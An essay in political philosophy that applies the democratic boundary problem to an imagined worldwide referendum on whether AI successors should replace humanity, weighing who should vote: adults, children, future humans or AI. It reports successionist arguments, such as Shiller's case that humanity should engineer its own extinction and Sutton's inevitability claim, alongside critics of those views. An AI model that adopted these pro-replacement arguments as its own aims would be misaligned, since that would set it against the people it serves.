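# Who should vote on whether AI replaces humanity? The democratic boundary problem

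## What is the boundary problem, and what would the vote decide?

The boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group that makes a given democratic decision. Political philosophers call that group the demos, after the Greek word for "the people". Democratic rules such as one vote each and majority rule can operate only once a demos exists. Most writing on the problem deals with national borders, migrants and breakaway regions. The problem becomes much harder when the vote is on replacement, meaning that the human line ends and artificial intelligences inherit the world. Besides living adults, someone could make a case for including children, humans not yet born, existing AI systems, and even the AI successors that would exist only if the vote passed.

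A vote can go wrong without any fraud. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that the US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. It can hold the test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only US citizens, or beside the southern border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and a vast majority of its citizens choose the border. The count is honest, but the people who would be exposed to the fallout had no vote.

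Real disputes are usually less stark. Arrhenius discusses several in a later paper, *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. The Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government spoke for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would consider those boundaries unjust and a vote held within them a kind of gerrymandering. Both can be sincere democrats, but more democracy will not resolve their dispute, because they disagree about who should be included in the vote. On a smaller scale, Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges in which only city residents could vote, and many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have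 had a vote too.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the question of who makes up the people was "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers". Arrhenius quotes the remark and gives the example of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a competition between would-be leaders for the people's vote but never specified which people he meant. Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in a 1983 paper. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, and that it cannot also choose the group, because a vote on who may vote would itself need voters. He concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries by itself, and that democracy's admirers should claim less for it. Dahl reached a similar conclusion in 1989. Arrhenius thinks both were too pessimistic, though he agrees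 that they had found a fundamental difficulty in the idea of democracy.

Whelan conceded that however fair a community's procedures are, their results depend partly on "the previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions that defined the community". In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Paul Bowman (2022), Robert Goodin cites that admission and objects that leaving the problem unresolved undermines the legitimacy of everything a democracy enacts. Hardly anyone worries about this in an ordinary election, because people are used to the electorate they have inherited, roughly the adult citizens of an existing state. There is no customary electorate for a decision about the whole species.

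Most people who think the problem has an answer start from one of two principles. Under the all-affected principle, people should have a say in a decision if it affects their relevant interests. Under the all-subjected principle, they should have a say if it binds them as subjects of law or authority. The two principles lead to different answers in cases like a nuclear power station next to a border, which puts people across the border at risk without placing them under the laws of the state that builds it.

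Dahl supplied early versions of both, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. Dahl's version of the second says that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association", which excludes children. Excluding them may be harmless when the decision is a tax rate that they can vote to change in ten years, but it is less obviously harmless when they will never have a chance to change the decision.

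Miller thinks the debate has focused too much on who gets a vote. He separates three things that any democracy has to fix: its constituency (who takes part), its domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and its scope (which issues it may decide). Ideally these match, so that a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for the place that they alone inhabit. Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. A referendum on replacement would have about the widest domain imaginable, the whole planet and everyone who might ever live on it. No group of people alive today matches that domain. The referendum's scope is also open to challenge, since one might doubt that anyone has the right to decide such a thing.

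### Who thinks that AI should succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by worthy AI successors would be acceptable or good. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes a moral argument for it. If people can give future generations a significantly better world with comparatively little sacrifice, they have a strong reason to do so. Shiller thinks it plausible that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and so creatures with better lives than human ones. He concludes that "we should engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to them. The argument depends heavily on whether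 creatures that replace our descendants count as a future generation in the sense that made the first premise attractive. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, the philosophers to whom the commentary replies, make a more modest proposal. They want artificial successors as insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change is going to wipe out humanity anyway.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that succession is coming whether or not anyone argues for it. His argument, which he gave in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. The successors might be AI systems or augmented humans, and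 Sutton allows that some of the possible outcomes are bad. He still urges people to embrace the transition "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", as he puts it in the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*. Inevitability would not by itself make the change a good one. The first step of the argument also describes how the world is run now, which could change, and a referendum that bound everyone would be a counterexample to it. Daniel Faggella, another podcaster, is more interested in the conditions for succession. In the notes to *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his "Worthy Successor" series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

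Critics object to different parts of this. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why they spread. He argues that people who build AI and know the arguments about its risks are under some strain, which they can relieve by believing a story in which replacement is heroic or destined. That would explain why the belief is popular without showing that it is mistaken, as Kulveit more or less concedes by setting aside the question of truth. In an appendix, he objects directly that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to be sure what replacement would destroy, and that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to succession are force and trickery. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises a narrower doubt, about successors with no subjective experience. It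 describes a world full of systems that succeed brilliantly at playing games and proving theorems, with no conscious observer to notice, and doubts that such a world would have much value. It also raises the worry that preparing successors would take effort away from preventing human extinction, but accepts as a fair reply that working only on prevention, with no fallback, would be irresponsible.

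### Why put it to a vote

In many disputes about technology, people can each act on their own view. Someone who dislikes AI can often avoid using it, and a couple can have children whatever their neighbours think. Replacement doesn't allow this, because a person who wants humanity to continue cannot have that privately while the human line ends around them, and a successionist cannot have replacement while humanity keeps the world. Humans and AI successors might be able to share the future as a compromise, which plenty of people would no doubt prefer, but voting on that would be a different and easier question.

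The other reason is that replacement can't be undone. Losing an ordinary election is tolerable partly because today's minority may win the next one. If humans stop having children, they have a few decades to change their minds, while some of them are still young enough to start again. After that, no later human electorate can reverse the choice. Keeping humanity going is less final, at least in practice. Kulveit grants that a wiser future humanity might want to hand over to AI after reflection, and a decision to wait would leave it free to do so.

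Even Sutton, despite his talk of inevitability, told Patel that change ought to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". It is unclear what "voluntary" would mean for an outcome that everyone shares. If each person must agree, a single refusal would stop replacement, and among eight billion people someone will refuse. If it means something weaker, some people will get a future they did not choose because enough others chose it. Voting is the usual way to decide what counts as enough, though how large the majority should be is a separate question from who may vote. An episode of the London Futurists podcast with Faggella discussed a moment when the public realises that the political question that now outweighs all others is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. If such a moment came, demands for a vote would be unsurprising.

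Kulveit writes that current humans have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all the humans who might come later, which would rule out the referendum altogether. In Miller's terms, this objection is about scope, since it means the matter is not ours to decide, however "we" is defined. The objection has some merit, but cancelling the referendum would not guarantee that nobody decides. A few companies or governments could bring about replacement by themselves, or it could result from many smaller choices that nobody thought of as a decision about the species. The objection also assumes that people who do not exist yet have a claim on the outcome, and whether they do is a large part of the boundary problem.

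### An invented referendum

A made-up case helps show how much the result of the vote depends on the choice of demos. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

The world holds a single referendum with two options. Under option R, for replacement, humans stop having children, everyone alive lives out a natural life, and AI successors inherit the world. Under option C, for continuation, humanity goes on and nobody ever makes those successors. Of the 6 billion adults, 3.5 billion would be slightly better off under R, by 1 unit each, and 2.5 billion would be worse off, by 4 units each. The 2 billion children would each lose 5 units under R. Two further groups have no members yet. If C wins, 100 billion more humans will eventually live. If R wins, 1,000 billion AI successors will.

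| Group | Number | Exists under | What R or C means for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults better off under R | 3.5 billion | both options | gains 1 from R |
| Adults better off under C | 2.5 billion | both options | loses 4 from R |
| Children | 2 billion | both options | loses 5 from R |
| Future humans | 100 billion | C only | has a life worth 50 if C wins |
| AI successors | 1,000 billion | R only | has a life worth 50 if R wins |

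The units measure how well someone's life goes. For people who are already alive, the figure is their stake, which is how much better or worse one option is for them than the other. The adults who gain might, for example, have no wish for children and look forward to the comforts that capable machines would bring to their old age. Those who lose might have hoped for grandchildren, or have spent their lives on work that makes sense only if somebody carries it on. The children lose most because they would grow old in an emptying world with nobody younger than themselves. The 50 in the bottom two rows is instead the worth of a whole life. Whether a being can have a stake of 50 in its own existence is a separate dispute.

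The example also assumes that everyone votes for whichever option makes their own life go better. Real voters would not all do this. A reader convinced by Shiller might vote for R even if it made their own life worse, and a childless adult who would gain a good deal from R might vote for C out of loyalty to the species. Leaving out such motives ensures that any change in the result comes from a change in who votes or in how the votes count.

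Two more assumptions favor the successionists. The AI successors have lives worth living, which removes the doubt about whether they are conscious, and nobody dies early. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides ethical positions on human extinction into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of later humans is an additional loss. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without us would be better. The killing is much of the reason the first two camps would share for opposing a violent takeover by AI. Without it, reasonable people might vote either way.

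If each person has one vote and only adults take part, R wins by 3.5 billion to 2.5 billion, or about 58 per cent of the vote. If the 2 billion children also count, with somebody casting each child's vote in that child's interest, all their votes go to C, which wins by 4.5 billion to 3.5 billion, or about 56 per cent. No adult changes sides between the two counts, and replacement is exactly as good or bad for each person in both. Both counts are arithmetically correct, and much like the Unionist and the nationalist, supporters of R and C can each call the count they win the democratic one.

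Letting more people vote does not always change the result. Miller warns that the old majority may still outvote a newly admitted group. Here the children do change it, because the adults' margin for R is 1 billion and all 2 billion children are on C's side. But C needs more than 1.5 billion of their votes to win, so if a quarter of the children stood to gain from R, the referendum would end in a tie.

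## Can a vote settle who gets to vote?

Supporters of R and supporters of C each accept only one of the two counts. A preliminary vote on whether to include the children wouldn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on who takes part. Suppose people still vote for whatever serves their interests. If only adults take part, the 3.5 billion who gain from R will vote to keep the children out, since R loses once the children are included, and they will win by the same 3.5 billion to 2.5 billion. If children take part too, they will side with the other 2.5 billion adults and vote themselves in, by 4.5 billion to 3.5 billion. Each electorate would vote to keep its own membership, so choosing between them would take an earlier vote on who may take part in the preliminary one. That vote would split in the same way, as would any vote before it.

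Using a vote to decide who gets to vote leads to an infinite regress, because each vote needs an electorate that another vote would have to choose. Nobody can hold infinitely many referendums, and stopping at some level would not help, since the result there depends on who votes at that level.

Whelan's conclusion that democratic theory cannot settle boundaries from within follows quite naturally. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) quotes his remark that democracy is practicable only when people can accept a solution that history has given them. History has given no such solution for the replacement vote. Goodin thinks Whelan's view undermines the legitimacy of later decisions. He also points out that if democratic theory sets no terms for membership, no choice of members can violate it. A referendum on replacement open only to successionists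 would then be as democratic as one open to everybody.

*The Demos and Its Critics* (Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg, 2019) argues that treating the problem as insoluble makes it harder to criticise existing electorates. Some writers welcome the idea because it seems to free them to make such criticisms, but the paper's argument seems right. A parent who objects that the first count left out the children needs a standard that the count failed to meet, and someone who thinks the problem insoluble has given up on finding one.

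Arrhenius thinks Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as a method of making decisions and democracy as an ideal. The method can't determine by itself whom to include, and it was never meant to. People adopt it for a reason, perhaps because it promotes welfare or distributes influence fairly, and the same reason should guide whom they include.

### Three problems under one name

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson develop this reply. They argue that the literature conflates three problems, about procedure, the concept of democracy and the value of democracy, and that all three can be solved.

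The procedural problem, the regress, makes democracy impossible only if the rules for a democratic decision, including the rule about who votes, must come from an earlier democratic decision, whose own rules came from a still earlier one, and so on. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson deny that democracy requires this, since standard definitions contain no such condition. They imagine a monarch who is about to resign and hand power to the people, and who first guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case. The people then debate an issue and decide it unanimously by vote. Nobody voted for the rule the monarch set, and the people might even have rejected it if asked, yet their decision still looks democratic. Similarly, a king's decree is still monarchical even if his subjects once voted to have a king. Every existing electorate also has undemocratic decisions somewhere in its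 past, so the condition would mean that nobody has ever made a democratic decision or ever could. A determined defender of the regress might accept that, but many people who worry about the regress also believe that we ought to decide some things democratically.

This answers one complaint about the replacement vote. If the United Nations set the rules, the losers could not reject the result merely because nobody had voted on those rules. But it doesn't settle which rules the United Nations should set. If the monarch had given the vote only to landowners, the decision would look much less democratic, even though the rules would have come from the same source. So something other than the source of the rules must make an electorate the right one.

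The conceptual problem is whether the meaning of "democracy" could determine who gets to vote. Dahl objected that Schumpeter's definition of democracy left "the people" unspecified. If the members of the Soviet Politburo voted democratically among themselves while ruling the party, which ruled the state, which ruled everyone else, the Soviet Union would count as a democracy whose people were the Politburo. Goodin infers that the idea of democracy must include some principle of membership, and he proposes the all-affected principle because it counts everyone's interests equally. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson are sceptical. The all-subjected principle seems to distribute power just as equally, and some philosophers defend a version of the all-affected principle that gives people unequal power, apparently without misusing the word "democracy". So perhaps the concept doesn't determine a particular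 electorate. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think it doesn't have to, as long as the reasons for valuing democracy do. Vuko Andrić, a contributor to Bowman's volume, is more optimistic about the concept, and argues for the all-subjected principle from the links between democracy and self-government.

The Politburo example applies easily to replacement. If the boards of the leading AI companies voted on it among themselves, few people would call the decision democratic, however fair the count. The example is less useful for choosing between an electorate of adults and one that also includes children. Both give each member one vote, and supporters of either can call it democratic without misunderstanding the word.

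The value-focused problem arises if even the reasons for wanting democracy don't settle who belongs in the electorate. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that at least some of these reasons do settle it. If democracy is valuable because people can influence the decisions that affect them, then the electorate should include the people whom a decision affects. The philosopher Niko Kolodny values democracy as part of living together as social equals, which suggests an electorate of people who have social relations with one another. On this view, humans would do nothing wrong by leaving Martians out of their decisions if the two never interacted. Someone who follows Schumpeter and values democracy because it regularly replaces ruling elites should choose whichever electorate best secures that turnover.

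In the replacement vote, the first of these values would be a reason to include at least the children, since they lose more than anyone else alive. The third has little bearing on the choice, because a single referendum on the future of the species does not remove a government. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson discuss a fourth possibility as an objection to their approach, namely that democracy is valuable only because it maximises welfare. The right electorate would then be whichever one produced the most welfare, however strange its membership. They reply that this strangeness is a problem for that view of democracy, not for their approach.

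In the invented referendum, living people would gain 3.5 billion units from R and lose 20 billion, so someone who counts only their welfare should let the children vote, so that C wins. Someone who also counts the lives of future humans and AI successors will find R far better, and should exclude the children. Both must decide which outcome is better before choosing the voters, which makes the vote pointless.

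The value-based approach at least replaces an endless series of votes with an argument about why democracy matters. But people disagree about that too, and Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson accept that different values will produce different electorates. In a settled country, the values probably produce much the same electorate, since neighbours affect each other, live under the same institutions and choose the same government. They produce different electorates when the people considered for inclusion include those not yet born.

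### Why should being affected or bound give anyone a vote?

Bengtson's doctoral dissertation, *Who Should Decide?* (2020), argues that the two standard principles are groundless, because the values that are supposed to support them do not explain why any particular person should have a vote.

Defenders of both principles often argue that if other people's decisions shape or bind my life, I can govern myself only by taking part in them. Bengtson replies, following the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, that taking part can leave a person less self-governing. When a private choice is put to a democratic vote, each voter gains a tiny share of control over everyone else's life and loses a large share of control over their own. For example, couples normally decide for themselves whether to have children. The referendum would instead give each partner one vote among 6 billion on whether anybody may have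 children at all, which would leave them less self-governing.

Bengtson argues that the group's self-government does not explain why any particular member must have a vote either, because the group would govern itself just as well if that member stayed at home. He also finds a dilemma in basing the all-subjected principle on fairness. If fairness only means treating like claims alike, giving nobody a vote would satisfy it. If it means giving people what they are owed, someone must first show that they are owed a vote, which is what the principle was meant to establish.

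Protecting people's interests is perhaps the most natural reason for giving them a vote, but it has a similar problem. Miller's warning that the old majority may outvote newcomers applies most strongly to a single person, since adding one child to the roll wouldn't change the result. The children as a group seem to have a claim, because together they do change it. But C would also win if a lottery gave votes to 1.2 billion of them and left out the other 800 million, whose interests would be just as well protected. This supports Bengtson's point about particular people. Still, most of us would think the children who lost the lottery had a complaint, which would have to be about their standing rather than the result.

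Standing is central to relating as equals, an idea of Kolodny's that Bengtson explores as an alternative value. On the account Bengtson adopts, two people are socially related in the relevant way if they can adjust their conduct to each other's and hold a dialogue. People alive today cannot do this with people who will live in two hundred years. He therefore concludes that future people should have no part in present democratic decisions, even about climate policy. By the same reasoning, neither the 100 billion future humans nor the 1,000 billion AI successors would get a vote on replacement. Read literally, the test would not rule out an existing AI system that can hold a conversation and adjust to its partner, though whether such a system could be anybody's equal is a separate question.

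The test also gives awkward results for children. A twelve-year-old passes it and a newborn does not, and Bengtson thinks competence matters only if the value behind democracy makes it matter. Suppose the children's ages are spread evenly from birth to seventeen. If everyone aged nine or over may vote, exactly 1 billion children join the electorate and the referendum is a tie. C wins if the threshold is eight, and R wins if it is ten. One could avoid this problem by saying that infants already live in society with the rest of us and will soon be able to answer back. This is sensible, but it extends the test to relationships that have not yet developed, and a defender of future people will ask why it should not extend further.

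### Changing the question instead of the electorate

*On the Demos and Its Kin*, a 2012 article on nationalism and the boundary problem, argues that the demos is in principle unbounded, which would leave no boundary to vote on. A worldwide referendum already ignores national borders, but the dispute about the children remains. Lagerspetz (2015) also observes in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that even ardent cosmopolitans would not let a world government decide every issue, so a question isn't necessarily a proper one for a referendum just because the whole world can vote in it.

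Miller distinguishes between constituency, domain and scope. When they do not match, one can change any of the three. The usual remedy is to add voters, but people who do not exist cannot vote. Narrowing the domain would confine the decision to those who choose it, for instance in a region whose inhabitants all agree to have no more children and to leave their land to machines. Humanity would continue elsewhere, so that would no longer be replacement. Narrowing the scope would mean keeping replacement off the ballot, or allowing votes only on steps that later voters could reverse.

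To choose among such changes, Miller appeals to two values, political equality and solidarity. By political equality he means an equal opportunity to influence results, which requires more than giving each person one vote. A single decision rarely provides it, because the majority normally gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over a series of decisions, each member can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. Political equality therefore favours a stable group of people whose interests are linked and who will keep making decisions together. Living adults belong to such a group, and today's children soon will. Future humans would join it only if C won, and AI successors only if R won, so the result of the referendum would determine the later members of its own demos.

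Miller values solidarity because it makes losers more willing to comply and winners more willing to look for something the losers can live with. Theorists disagree about where it comes from. If working together over time is enough, existing AI systems might eventually share in it. If people need a shared identity beforehand, the demos would probably be human, and many people's loyalties would extend to descendants they will never meet. On either view, I doubt that eight billion strangers have enough solidarity for this vote. Someone who had hoped for grandchildren is unlikely to accept R because a majority elsewhere preferred it, and the ballot includes no compromise that the winners could offer. Miller allows that democracy is sometimes the wrong way to decide a matter, and a vote by a worldwide electorate that lacks both equality and solidarity may be such a case.

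### Correcting the electorate afterwards

Many electorates started out too narrow, and later voters widened them. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, as Goodin recounts, the *Poor Man's Guardian* trusted that the people about to gain the vote would help the rest to gain it. But once middle-class people had the vote, they mostly didn't help, and they wanted to conserve institutions they had previously attacked. Even so, workers and women won the vote over the following century, and could then help to change laws that parliament had made without them. Similarly, Miller points out that people have sometimes redrawn borders to create working democracies where the old borders enclosed populations that found it hard to live together.

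Later voters could also correct an adults-only vote for R, but only while some of them were still young enough to have children. If ages are again assumed to be evenly spread, 1 billion of today's children would become adults within nine years. Leaving aside deaths and changes of mind, the adult electorate would then be evenly divided, and a year later it would have a majority for C. Two adults-only votes held ten years apart would thus have opposite results, and R would last only if the first electorate could stop the second from reopening the question.

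If the wrong electorate chose C, a later generation could hold another referendum with a better electorate, whatever the first ballot had promised. If R won, the only voters left to review the decision would eventually be the AI successors, who would owe their existence to it.

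## Would the votes of living adults be enough?

There is a good case for leaving the referendum to living adults. Option R needs a rule that nobody has children. Adults can understand such a rule, decide whether to obey it, and answer to other people if they break it. They can also authorise someone to carry out the result. A two-year-old can do none of these things, and neither can someone who will be born a century from now. In 1830 the English journalist William Cobbett defended denying the vote to the insane on similar grounds. Since the law "demands no duty at their hands", he wrote, "they ought to have no hand in making it". Goodin and Arrhenius quote him in Bowman's volume as relying on the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a decision binds.

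The claim that adults can authorise the result is the most doubtful part of this case. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Nobody could take back a handover to AI successors after the last humans had died. The remaining argument is about obeying a rule and answering for it, and whether it supports an adults-only vote depends on who is subject to the rule. In 1979 Dahl gave every person subject to a government and its laws an unqualified right to belong to the demos, with no mention of age. By 1989 he was writing of "all adults" in one place and, in another, of everyone except transients and people incapable of caring for themselves. The second 1989 wording would exclude babies but not most sixteen-year-olds.

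### What it takes to be subject to a decision

Andrić defends the principle by appealing to the meaning of "democracy". He starts from the platitude that democracy is government of the people by the same people. A group governs itself only if the people who make a decision are exactly the people over whom they make it. Democracy also gives every member of the group an equal right to take part. So people should be entitled to take part in a decision if, and only if, the group is making it over them, which Andrić takes to mean that the decision binds or coerces them. Someone may have good reasons to prefer a different electorate, but on this view the result would only resemble democracy.

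He then compares the principle with its rival, the all-affected principle, by imagining decisions that one state makes at another's expense. State A might subsidise its timber industry when state B's citizens badly need A to subsidise metal instead. Or it might demolish an old church that is holy to pilgrims from B, to make room for housing. It seems acceptable for A to decide these matters alone, but not to decide alone to invade B, or to build heavy industry where the wind will carry the pollution into B's cities. Andrić denies that the missing votes explain the difference, because A would still have no right to invade if B's citizens could vote on the invasion but were outnumbered by A's.

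Someone could say the same about children and replacement. If the adults had preferred R by 5 billion to 1 billion, all 2 billion children could have voted for C and still lost by 5 billion to 3 billion, and anything that made R unfair to them would have been just as unfair. This shows that having a vote doesn't always protect people. It is less convincing as an argument that they don't need one, because an action can be wrong for two reasons, and removing one leaves the other. Andrić's own account also seems to count against an adults-only vote. A ban on having children will bind today's children as soon as they are old enough to have any, so the adults would be deciding for people outside their group. He could reply that children are not competent to vote, but his argument deliberately sets competence aside as a separate consideration.

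Writers also disagree about what it means to be subject to a law. Many define it by coercion, so that a law's subjects are the people the authorities could force to obey it. Ludvig Beckman, another contributor to Bowman's volume, accepts the all-subjected principle but rejects this reading. A highway robber coerces his victims without laying down any rules, and some laws, such as those that set out how to marry, give people powers instead of threatening them. The coercion reading also gives a strange result in the referendum. There is no world police force, so if a worldwide ban on having children relied on conscience, it would have no subjects and nobody would be entitled to vote on it.

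A legal reading avoids this by counting people as subject to a law if a court could in principle apply it to them, however unlikely that is. In *The Boundaries of Democracy*, Beckman (2023) develops a broader version that covers clubs and international bodies as well as states. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, he argues that any system of rules claims legitimate authority to regulate people's conduct, and that everyone covered by that claim is subject to the system. A referendum that announced a rule for the whole world would therefore claim authority over everyone, even if nobody could enforce it. He describes a subject as someone whom the decision-makers expect to comply. That may be the best support the principle offers for an adult electorate, since nobody expects a newborn to comply with anything, though people do expect it of older children.

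Goodin and Arrhenius think that every reading has a flaw, largely because laws can specify whom they apply to in different ways. One of their examples is the United States conscription law of 1917, which required men aged twenty-one to thirty to register. On a narrow interpretation, it imposed a duty only on men of that age living in the country, so only they should have had a vote on it. On a wide interpretation, it imposed a conditional duty on everyone in the world to register if they were men of that age living in the United States, so everyone in the world should have had a vote. To get a normal national electorate, one has to interpret the territorial condition narrowly and the conditions of age and sex widely. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this assumes the answer it was meant to prove.

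The same problem arises with the ban on having children. Interpreted narrowly, it binds only people who can have them, so women past the menopause would have no vote on it. Interpreted widely, it forbids everyone, including five-year-olds, to have a child if they are ever able to. Neither interpretation picks out all living adults and nobody else.

Goodin and Arrhenius also dispute the claim, made by supporters of the all-subjected principle, that it fits existing practice better than the all-affected principle does. They argue that many laws are written to apply worldwide, such as the American law that forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists, and that the all-subjected principle would give the whole world a vote on them. This is a problem for anyone using the principle to justify the electorates that states already have, but not for a referendum that is meant to be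 worldwide.

They also point out that governments make momentous decisions that aren't laws, such as going to war or leaving a treaty. Part of R is like this. Its ban on having children tells people what to do, but its transfer of the world to AI successors need not impose a duty on anyone. If there were no ban, and the human line ended because people lost interest in having children and machines took over what was left, there might be no subjects in the legal sense. People would still want a say, which would be hard to explain with the all-subjected principle. For reasons like this, Goodin and Arrhenius suspect that being subject to a decision is just one important way of being affected by it.

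### Which adults, and in which country?

Even if only adults vote, someone has to decide which ones. Beckman lists citizens whom many states still bar from voting, including prisoners, people with mental disabilities and people living abroad. Living abroad would not matter in a worldwide vote, and a ban on having children would apply to prisoners as much as to anyone else. Some adults with severe mental disabilities could not follow the question, but many children could, so the ability to follow it does not separate adults from children.

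Older voters raise a less familiar problem, because they could vote for a ban on having children that wouldn't restrict them. Goodin and Arrhenius discuss the argument that giving a vote to people who aren't subject to a decision may be harmless if they have no interest in it, because they will stay at home or vote more or less at random. But they also think people rightly object to the elections of apartheid South Africa, in which only non-black voters could decide on laws that governed only black people. A seventy-year-old who votes to stop thirty-year-olds from having children is doing nothing as unjust, and may care a great deal about grandchildren who have not been born yet. Still, such a voter would be imposing a duty that no longer burdens them. Older people also wouldn't vote at random in the invented referendum, since some of them stand to gain from the comforts that machines would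 bring to their old age.

A vote in a single country would leave out far more people. Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results were bound to have profound consequences for them. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd. Suppose a country with 300 million adults chooses R by 160 million votes to 140 million. The winners make up less than 3 per cent of the world's 6 billion adults. If the result applies only in that country, people elsewhere go on having children and humanity survives. If it is meant to apply everywhere, it binds billions of people who had no part in making it, which the all-subjected principle rules out. The all-affected principle also rules it out, because R would change people's lives wherever they lived.

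The country might instead pass no law for foreigners but build successors that later displaced people everywhere. Until then, nobody abroad would be subject to its rules, so the all-subjected principle would give foreigners no vote. Andrić could still condemn the decision, as he condemns the invasion, for reasons unrelated to democratic inclusion. But anyone who thinks foreigners should have had a say, as well as a right to be left alone, needs a different principle.

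Some theorists defend national electorates on democratic grounds. Sarah Song, in a 2012 article subtitled *Why the Demos Should Be Bounded by the State*, argues that electorates drawn around affected interests or coercion would be too large and unstable for political equality and solidarity. In her view, a state can secure the conditions for equality, is the main place where people develop solidarity, and gives representatives a clear set of constituents to answer to. She also rejects a global demos under a world state.

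These reasons only partly apply to a worldwide referendum. It has no representatives, so their link to constituents doesn't matter, and an electorate that votes only once has less need to be stable. The lack of solidarity among eight billion strangers is harder to dismiss. One could respect Song's argument by letting each country vote separately and adopting R only if all of them chose it. But a single small country could then block R, so in practice this rule would amount to choosing C. If a majority of countries were enough, people in the other countries would be bound by a result that their own demos had rejected.

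Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, holds that democratic legitimacy concerns only a state's own citizens. On that view, a national vote for R might be legitimate at home but would give people in other countries no reason to accept the result, and R needs them to stop having children too. Goodin's chapter in Bowman's volume suggests a further reply. He explains that electorates are territorial because people once dealt mostly with those who lived nearby, so drawing an electorate around a territory was a fairly good way of including the people its decisions affected. Where people's actions reach across the world, he argues, the same reasoning favours including people far away. That would apply to replacement, which would affect people everywhere.

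### Children

Children are the hardest group to justify excluding from the vote. Most would outlive the adults who voted and would have to obey the rule for longer. A five-year-old girl would spend about thirty years able to have children but forbidden to, while the ban might make a difference to a forty-four-year-old woman for only a year or two.

Goodin and Arrhenius discuss a seventeen-year-old American boy and the law that requires men to register for military service at eighteen. On a narrow interpretation he is not subject to the law yet, but he will be within a year without doing anything. They contrast him with men in Iran, who would come under that country's dress rules for women only if they chose to have a sex change. They also discuss an Australian who might move to Sweden and so come under a law there on betting websites, but who could avoid the law by staying away. Children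 are in the American boy's position, because they grow up without choosing to. Goodin and Arrhenius also suggest that people can be more or less subject to laws, depending on how long the laws apply to them, which might explain why tourists get no vote. By that measure, a five-year-old has a stronger claim to a vote than almost any adult, and elderly voters have the weakest claim.

Children are usually excluded on the grounds that they lack competence. A small child could not grasp what R means, and an older one might copy a parent or a popular video. These are serious worries, and there is also a case for sparing an eight-year-old any responsibility for the end of humanity. But states rarely test whether adults understand what they are voting on. Experience also helps adults less here than it does with taxes or schools, because nobody has experienced replacement. Even if toddlers are incompetent,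 an intelligent fifteen-year-old may be no worse placed to decide than many fifty-year-old voters.

Rost argues that theories of government have always rested on the assumption that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar mental ability, which would be false if a superintelligence ruled humans. It has always been false for small children, too. People accept that adults should rule children partly because it is temporary, and each generation takes over in its turn. After a vote for R, today's children would still grow up and have their turn at running schools and budgets, but by then it might be too late to bring back the human line.

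Goodin and Arrhenius recall Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after nineteen years, by which time he reckoned most of the generation that made it would have died. If R had to be renewed on that schedule, today's newborns could vote on it at nineteen, and an adults-only vote now would be easier to defend. But voters would then be deciding on a nineteen-year pause in births, which is a different referendum, because replacement would need the agreement of several electorates, including the one that today's children will join.

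Lowering the voting age is a simpler reform, but C wins only if the age drops to eight. If the children's ages are again spread evenly, letting people vote from sixteen adds about 220 million votes for C, and R still wins with about 56 per cent. Letting them vote from twelve leaves R with between 52 and 53 per cent. Few people who want votes for teenagers would go down to eight, so R would still win even if they are entirely right that teenagers are competent to vote. Younger children's interests would be counted only if adults acted for them.

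A defender of the adult electorate can say that adults already consider their children's interests when they vote. In the invented referendum, people vote for whatever makes their own lives better, but real parents often put their children first. An adult who gains 1 unit from R and has a child who loses 5 may well vote for C, and many parents would consider that choice obvious. R leads by 1 billion votes among adults, so the vote would be tied if 500 million of its 3.5 billion supporters, or one in seven, switched to C. If any more switched, C would win.

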